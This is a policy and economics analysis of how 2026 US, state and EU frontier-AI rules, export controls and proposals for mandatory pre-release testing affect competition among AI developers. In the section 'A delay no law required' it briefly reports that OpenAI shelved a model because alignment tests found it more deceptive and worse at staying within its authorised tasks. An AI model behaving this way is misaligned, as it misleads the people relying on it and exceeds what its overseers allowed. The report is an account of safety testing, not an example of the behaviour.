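The export controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly 19. News reports rounded this to two weeks (Fortune, 2026) or roughly three weeks (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

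The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the directive under export law, on national security grounds, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Digital Applied (2026), a technology consultancy, identifies it as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. Such a letter lets the bureau require one company to get a licence to export a particular product, without first writing a general rule. A consultancy's blog is a weak source for a point of law, but the official letter that ended the controls is consistent with this account. In that letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", even for giving foreigners in the United States access to the models.

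The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic complained in a statement that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials had found potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse. Officials lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters.

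OpenAI's case is harder to document. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, reported that GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government then worked closely with OpenAI until the launch on 9 July. If both accounts are right, the restriction lasted at least 13 days. As far as is known, the government issued no public order and used no legal power. It only made a request, which OpenAI had good reason to accept after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

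Anthropic does not appear to have published how much income it lost. A model that earned $1 billion a year would miss about $52 million of sales in 19 days if no customer switched to another Anthropic model. Many probably did switch, which would make the loss smaller. Customers who moved to a competitor and stayed there would make it larger.

Both companies kept selling their older models throughout. A start-up with only one model would have lost all its income, as Cruise did when California withdrew its driverless permits. The start-up would also have had to persuade the same officials with far less money and political attention. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need systems for checking users' nationality. Such systems are another fixed cost, which large companies can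 spread over more customers.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August about its treatment of both companies. In the letter, quoted by CyberScoop, they accepted that the government may have had real security concerns but criticised standards that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They also noted that the share price of a Chinese AI developer on a US trade blacklist had nearly doubled while Anthropic was under the controls. This is consistent with the idea that pausing one company's sales helps its competitors, but one share price over less than three weeks is weak evidence.

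The Foundation for American Innovation argued that the executive order had created a licensing system in practice, even though it was nominally voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress later reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The June events support them in part. The government showed that it could remove a model from the market within hours, so any developer asked to submit one voluntarily has to consider what might follow a refusal. But the government used a power that it already had before the executive order.

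### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework setting out the detailed terms on which developers would share their models. The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline but did not publish the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

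On 4 August the White House went through the framework with company staff. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those attending, but Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. Both accounts can be true if a few small companies attended and most were not invited. Uninvited companies did not know what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

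*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three anonymous sources who said that the review would focus on the top US products and exempt open-source and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are often cheaper to use and have not matched the leading closed models.

An exemption of this kind helps some entrants, but it depends on how a company distributes its model, not on the company's size. A large company that publishes its model would escape the review, while a start-up that sells access to an equally capable closed model would not. The exemption also leaves a security gap. The government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers the company controlled, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

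The framework was still secret on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and there were no reports of its publication in the following weeks. On 1 September, a nonprofit organisation had sued for its release. The group wants the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*).

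### Whether secrecy favours the largest developers

On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right, including the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of it for security or confidentiality. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "unduly influence market structure", enable regulatory capture and entrench the biggest developers' models.

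Later applicants for medical device approval seem to have won it faster once the FDA had published guidance, which supports the coalition on one point. An AI start-up cannot learn from the first developers' experience in the same way if the terms stay secret. The three developers that commented on the draft had a chance to shape those terms to suit themselves, but nobody outside the process can check whether they did. Even an agency that favours no company, as in Carpenter's model, would probably be quicker with companies it already knew.

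The secrecy probably does little direct harm for now. A developer without a model near the top in cyber capability has nothing to submit, and open models are reportedly exempt. The secrecy would most affect the few companies that keep their models closed and are close to catching up with the leaders. Such a company might have to decide how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it knows whether the government will want to test the result, or what it will ask for.

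The administration has defended both the review and its decision not to publish the framework. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another official told Axios that the White House was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that it had no duty to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. The order does not require publication, but it classifies only the process for measuring cyber capability. Secrecy makes some sense there because developers could train a model to avoid a test they had seen. That reason does not apply to the procedure for submitting a model or the criteria for choosing partners.

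In *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, Gold (2026) reports that two senators asked in October whether industry had influenced the framework. The government could also influence the companies. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) that staff of the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If political officials can affect the tests, a developer's relations with the White House might matter as much as its experience with testing. Protect Democracy warns of this and accuses the administration of having used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another.

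### Laws in US states and the European Union

The state and EU laws are public and apply whether or not a developer agrees to them. They mostly require developers to document how they manage serious risks, publish or submit some of that documentation, and report accidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold to decide which models are subject to its strictest requirements.

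| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Threshold for the main duties | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Size test for the heaviest duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million | None |
| Due at release | Public report on the model, with risk assessments from large developers | Similar | Technical documentation and an assessment of serious risks |
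| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Wait before release | None | None | None |

Under SB 53, any developer above the threshold must publish a short report on a new model, including its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Affiliated companies' revenue counts towards the $500 million, so a small developer owned by a giant one must meet these requirements too. All of this is due "before,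 or concurrently with" the release, so a developer can publish the report and start selling on the same day.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without having to wait for a regulator's approval. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on changes that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

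Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which is similar to the other two state laws and adds independent outside audits. These audits cost money, but they check a developer's practices on a regular schedule, so a new model does not have to wait for one.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more developers. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce any serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under the code of practice that most large developers have signed, the company sends the Commission a safety report by the time the model goes on sale, though in some cases the full report may follow up to 15 working days later. The Commission does not have to approve the report.

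Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to act after a model's release by demanding information, running its own evaluations, ordering changes, and restricting the model's availability in the EU or withdrawing it from the market. A cautious developer might therefore talk to the Commission before a launch and voluntarily delay it if officials seem worried.

The EU is stricter with small companies than California is. A start-up that crosses the threshold has much the same duties as Google. The maximum fine can also be a larger share of its turnover. For a company with sales of €50 million, a €15 million fine is 30% of turnover, though the Act requires fines to be proportionate. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork, but those above the threshold still have safety duties. The US framework reportedly exempts open models altogether.

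These duties cost little compared with a frontier model. If complying added $10 million to a sunk cost of $1 billion, the number of firms in the entry model would fall by about 0.5%. The compute thresholds also exclude developers that train capable models with less computing power. If these laws affect competition, they will more likely do so through fines, lawsuits or a withdrawal from the market than through paperwork. None of the laws gives a regulator time to test a model before its release, which is why Anthropic and others have proposed mandatory testing.

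### A delay no law required

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

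None of the laws in the table would have stopped the release. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments and to follow a published framework, but the company writes that framework itself. The executive order measures cyber capability, while OpenAI was concerned about the model's behaviour. The company may still have worried about lawsuits, its reputation or the kind of government action that Anthropic had faced in June, so the decision does not show what it would have done without outside pressure.

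OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay lasted only weeks. Meanwhile, the company kept selling an earlier Astra model that was only about a month old when the news broke. A start-up whose first model failed the same tests would have had nothing else to sell while it trained a replacement. It would have had a stronger reason to lower its standards, and in 2026 no regulator would have checked those standards before the release.

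## Frontier AI: the proposals for mandatory testing before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary review of new AI models. On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a compulsory one in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. He wanted the government to regulate them as the FAA regulates aircraft, with compulsory tests and the power to block or reverse a release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's two newest models off the market.

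Amodei says Anthropic had asked for less before because in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic has seen this with its own voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements can put 95% of the compliance work into things that matter little. The company therefore supported laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and test results. Amodei thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, settled the question of whether the risks are real, and he expects biological risks to follow.

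In the same essay, however, Amodei urges drug regulators to shorten a process that he puts at seven to eight years, because AI may soon produce many more drugs that work.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day in its Advanced AI Framework. A developer would have to follow the rules if it met two conditions:

- It trains models with more than 10^25 operations.
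- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Such a developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It would publish its safety procedures, a risk report every six months, and a document on each new model that was materially more capable than its earlier models or had weaker safeguards.

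An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would check this work using the unredacted reports and the most capable models, then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk. The framework is stricter than aviation practice on independence, since the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX. It is looser than type certification on timing, because Anthropic's evaluator reviews the latest risk report and the framework sets no waiting period before a launch.

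The essay is firm that the government should be able to stop an unsafe model. The framework calls this a difficult subject and offers options. An agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

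The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, a law could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

The third situation could create a wait that is not in the framework. If an evaluator can complain that two weeks were too short, a careful developer will let the evaluator set the timetable. Nobody knows yet how long evaluators will want. Pindyck's argument about unclear standards applies here. A company can finance a known wait of two months more easily than one that might last two weeks or six months.

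### A covered company with nothing to sell

A company with no revenue can fall under Anthropic's rules, because spending alone can meet the second condition. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product on sale. The framework would cover it in any year it spent more than $1 billion, provided it trained a large enough model.

There is a good reason to test models even when their makers have few customers or none. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon does not depend on how many customers its maker has, and thieves can steal a model that nobody sells. But a delay would hurt pre-revenue companies most. A company that spends $1 billion a year spends $83 million during each month it waits. That is about five times the monthly return that investors forgo on $1 billion already spent, which is $17 million at a 20% annual cost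 of capital. The money isn't wasted, because the staff would be working on the next model, but the company has to raise all of it from investors.

The cost of the evaluation itself would matter less. If evaluators charged a hypothetical $20 million a year, that fee would be 2% of that company's budget and 0.1% of the budget of a rival that spends $20 billion.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. It also proposes a compulsory evaluation but, unlike Anthropic's framework, ties it to each release. Once it had the staff and equipment, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test the most capable models before the public could use them. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its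 response to them.

Congress would also set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty. US drug law had a similar default before 1962, although the FDA could at least object. After Congress removed that default, the agency's reviews ran far past their legal limit. OpenAI therefore has a reason to want a deadline with consequences. A start-up gains even more from one than OpenAI, because it can plan its fundraising around a date.

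Khan (2026) reviews the plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan objects that CAISI would let models through untested whenever it was overloaded, and she suggests a limited extension instead. She also points out that publishing bad test results or suing afterward cannot undo a catastrophe.

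IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that a bill drafted in the same month would have given CAISI $100 million a year. Khan expects the agency to run short of expert staff before it runs short of computers, because it has to compete with AI developers' salaries.

OpenAI says it wants to avoid locking today's industry structure into law. Khan answers that the audits and evaluations would still be a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the top group, and that the plan doesn't specify the threshold or who pays. The start-up's most capable competitors would also help design the tests, because CAISI would develop its methods with the developers. Khan accepts that the government needs the developers' expertise, but wants it to publish the methods and keep the final say over them.

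Two other parts of the plan are relevant to competition. The plan would bar government agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised evaluation, which gives developers a commercial reason to take part even though CAISI has no veto. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that a civilian agency would do the testing, whereas the White House had put the National Security Agency in charge. A start-up without security clearances would probably find a civilian agency easier to deal with.

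### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that IAPP described was a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto. Even so, industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). In July its sponsors took out the parts on frontier models and introduced them separately (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The resulting FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

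The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The figures come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit |
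| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as the FDA weighs a drug, except that the model may already be on sale. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Without a renewal, the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days. A company with only one model and spending of $1 billion a year would spend about $370 million in that time.

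The bill would also limit the government. The secretary would have to publish conditions for lifting an order and, if the developer asked for a hearing, justify the order there. No federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. That rule might have prevented the directive against Anthropic in June, although officials could still argue that an export control rests on different grounds.

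The three proposals differ most in what happens after a bad result.

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's plan | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Independent body, perhaps later a government agency | CAISI | Licensed private verifier, for the largest developers only |
| When it looks | Regularly | Before each major release | Continuously |
| Power to stop a model | Several options, some through the courts | None | Emergency orders |
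| Fixed wait before release | None | Until CAISI finishes or its deadline passes | None |
| State laws on the same risks | Stay, unless the federal law is at least as strong | Federal law replaces them | Federal law replaces them |

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by autumn 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers. In Britain, the business secretary rejected mandatory testing in December 2026, so the UK AI Security Institute still depends on developers to give it access.

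### Whether approval suits AI at all

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who modelled the neutral drug regulator, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a rule that sets minimum experiments and makes permission to sell depend on them. They conclude that simply copying this approach would suit frontier AI poorly, for four reasons.

One difficulty with testing AI models before release is deciding when a changed model still counts as the one that was tested. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after the test. The 2026 proposals all address this. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification", OpenAI wants thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, and Anthropic's proposal would require new documents when a model becomes materially more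 capable. If every small update required a new test, developers would have to wait each time, but a loose rule would let them release a very different model on the basis of an old test.

Carpenter and Ezell's second reason is that a drug trial measures how often known kinds of harm occur, whereas nobody can list all the harms AI might cause or estimate how likely they are. In Carpenter's earlier model, waiting is worthwhile because each month of results makes the regulator less uncertain. If the regulator learns little from more testing, a longer wait mostly adds cost.

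AI can also harm people who never used the model. Responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that build on its model and the people who use it, whereas a drug regulator deals with one applicant. Testers in the developer's laboratory see little of what those companies and users will do with the model.

They don't rule out approval, but they suggest that governments first learn from lighter rules and better test methods. Anthropic similarly advises starting with a lighter form of enforcement and strengthening it as evaluators mature.

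### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Critics had made that charge against several companies for years. Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, described President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as "a clear case of regulatory capture" and a premature answer to unknown technical problems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that permits for advanced models would raise the cost of entry and leave the field to companies that could afford them.

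Vice President JD Vance took up the argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that when a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups.

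Amodei replied at the time that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, and that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers and did not want to harm them. Both points are true, but most of those customers build products on other companies' models. The argument concerns the few start-ups that want to train a frontier model themselves, and an exemption protects them only until they come close to doing so. Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, the best-funded of these start-ups would lose the exemption before their first sale.

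A second reply is that the companies asking for rules would have to obey them. Anthropic has offered to go further. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes its plan to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. But a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In the entry model, suppose customers spend 100 and entry costs 11. The market holds three firms, each earning 11.1. If a rule raises every firm's entry cost by 10%, to 12.1, only two firms can cover it, and each earns 25. Each remaining firm pays 1.1 more because of the rule but earns almost 14 more.

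If entry costs 5 instead, the same 10% drives no firm out and leaves each of the four 0.5 poorer. So the reply is sound when a rule costs too little to change the number of companies, as is probably true of the disclosure laws. It is weaker for a power to block models. In Thomas's estimates, the largest drug companies came out ahead in this way after 1962.

Defenders of regulation also point out that its opponents have money at stake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many AI start-ups, and Meta has spent heavily on its own models. Knowing this helps a reader discount what both sides say, but not judge which side is right about the effect on competition.

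### What companies did about three state bills

California's SB 1047, in 2024, was the first serious attempt to write rules for frontier AI. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and would have required a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which is evidence against the idea that large developers wanted rules in order to keep others out. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, although his AI company, xAI, was barely a year old.

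Anthropic neither fully supported nor fully opposed the bill. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had happened. After legislators weakened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. He now says he had mixed feelings about it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

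SB 53, which dropped the audits and mostly requires disclosure, did better. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, shortly before it became law. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI had asked California to treat developers that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with its own rules. Trade groups representing the large technology companies opposed the bill.

In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company had not taken a position on New York's RAISE Act and worried that the bill might endanger smaller companies. A year later Amodei listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had meanwhile become major backers of a political group with more than $100 million, which campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in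 February 2026, and Amodei has promised substantial funding for Anthropic's new proposals.

By June 2026 OpenAI was describing the California, New York and Illinois laws as a consensus that Congress should adopt. In July its head of global affairs presented them as the groundwork for a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

The record contradicts the simple version of the regulatory capture argument. The richest developers fought the strictest bill, and one of its few supporters in the industry owned a newcomer. Companies came to accept laws that required things they already did, such as publishing a safety framework. The textile firms in Viscusi's cotton-dust example behaved similarly. When OpenAI changed its mind, it also asked for federal law to replace the state laws. A single national rule would be cheaper for every developer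 that sells across the country, and it would stop any state from setting stricter rules.

Anthropic's lobbying record is less reassuring about its latest proposal. In 2024, when it was much smaller than OpenAI or Google, Anthropic wanted the state to have less power to act before harm occurred. In 2026, with some of the most capable models on the market, it wants the government to be able to block releases. Amodei says the evidence of danger has grown, and the hacking abilities of the 2026 models support that. But Anthropic's commercial interest changed over the same period, so its lobbying history doesn't show how much each contributed to the change in its position.

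### Where to draw the line

Motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to look at which companies the rules would cover. The table applies three of the rules to hypothetical companies whose revenue and spending are entirely AI-related and have been steady for three years.

| Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Largest training run | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 53 |
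|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Lowest tier | Lighter duties |
| $600 million | $300 million | 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Lowest tier | Full duties |
| $30 billion | $20 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Highest tier | Full duties |
| $30 billion | $20 billion | 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

As the first row shows, Anthropic's proposal applies to companies that meet a threshold for either revenue or spending, so it covers a rich company with no sales. The bill's upper tiers require both, so the same company stays in the lowest tier until its sales reach $50 million, and then has 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. The bill is much less demanding for an entrant, but a company could spend $6 billion over three years and release its first model with no outside check, unless the commerce secretary issued an emergency order.

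The last row shows the more serious problem, a large company that escapes the rules entirely. Regulators chose to measure training operations because a developer can count them in advance and because they used to be a fair guide to cost and capability. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

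The forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that many of the models used considerably less, and that the figure includes the later stages of training. One reply noted that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If they did, Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer in California and under the FRONTIER Act. But the duty to publish a report at release applies to each model separately, so most of its 2026 launches would not have triggered it.

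Anthropic's choice of limit also bears on the charge of regulatory capture. The company knew its own training figures when it proposed 10^25, and a limit of 10^26, which the FRONTIER Act and the state laws use, would have exempted most of its products. The lower limit also covers more of its competitors, but a company that only wanted to burden others would have had little reason to choose it.

The gap will probably widen. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria every year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) directs officials to consider such efficiency gains when they review the limit, but allows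 them only to raise it. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

A limit based on what a model can do would avoid this problem. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Trump's executive order already uses such a limit for hacking ability, and Anthropic expects that one may eventually replace its own. The drawback is that an entrant cannot know what its model will be able to do until it has paid for the training, whereas it can count its training operations beforehand. Someone also has to write the test, and Khan considers this the most lasting source of influence in OpenAI's plan, more than the law itself, because whoever writes the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous.

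Kaplan was responding to a third idea, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is a better guide to ability than a count of operations, because it also falls when a developer trains more efficiently. But it doesn't measure gains from the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model much better at hacking without getting closer to the limit.

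## How many developers could release a frontier model under each kind of rule

At the end of 2026, three companies were competing for the lead in general-purpose AI, and at least 19 others had their own models. During a compulsory wait before release, some of these companies would rely on income from older models and some would have no income. Others would not have to wait, because they publish their models for anyone to download or work outside the reach of US officials.

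### The companies at or near the frontier

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the contenders for first place, along with four other US developers and 15 Chinese ones. The list is one commentator's, and it leaves out developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a closed model on public sale matched its score on the Progress Index, a combined benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

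| Group | Companies | Age of the closed model that first matched the group's best open one, 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing for the lead | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Not applicable (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led) |
| Other US developers | Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | 177 days (Amazon's Ergo) |
| Chinese developers | Alibaba, Baichuan, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, iFlytek, Meituan, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, StepFun, Tencent, Xiaomi, Z.ai | 93 days (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

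Three companies are at the front, and at least two others, Moonshot and Amazon, are within six months of it. The gap has not narrowed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put the Chinese open models about four months behind. Both estimates probably understate the gap, because the leading companies may have had equally good models in private before they sold them.

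### What it costs to stay at the front

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic therefore spent at least about $4.5 billion on computing for research and development in six months, before salaries. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

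The final training run is a small part of this. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice. At the lower speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. The price and the 40% are assumptions, and Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more. But $140 million is about 3% of the company's research computing bill for half a year. Much of the rest presumably pays for experiments, including those that fail.

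Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected single training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, which would have excluded start-ups and left governments with only five to ten companies to regulate. Belfield added that the argument would weaken if training became much more efficient, which has since happened. The expensive part now seems to be finding out what to train. Followers that can learn this from published research spend much less, which may be why many Chinese companies have competitive models even though few companies are in the lead.

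Belfield also expected complying with safety rules to cost a small fraction as much as development, but gave no figure. The calculations below assume $100 million for each round of tests, a guess equal to about 2% of the cost of Anthropic's research computing over six months.

### What limits entry without any rule

A frontier developer has to reserve computing capacity years ahead. Reports of Anthropic's commitments vary, probably because they count different contracts. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives the lowest total, Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) counts $630 billion in seven contracts, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Even $567 billion is more than 60 times what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

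Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the contracts that Tully counted, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic can sustain this mismatch because it holds more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments. A start-up would have to persuade investors to guarantee years of payments before it had any customers.

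Entrants also have trouble reaching buyers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, add that good training data is scarce and that companies bid hard for the few people with the right skills. They also argue that most people use one assistant for everything, so a specialised model is hard to sell even when it is better at its speciality. Most of them work for Martian, which builds software that sends each query to the most suitable model, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

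Several companies have entered anyway. Xiaomi, best known for phones, released its first models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. It had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

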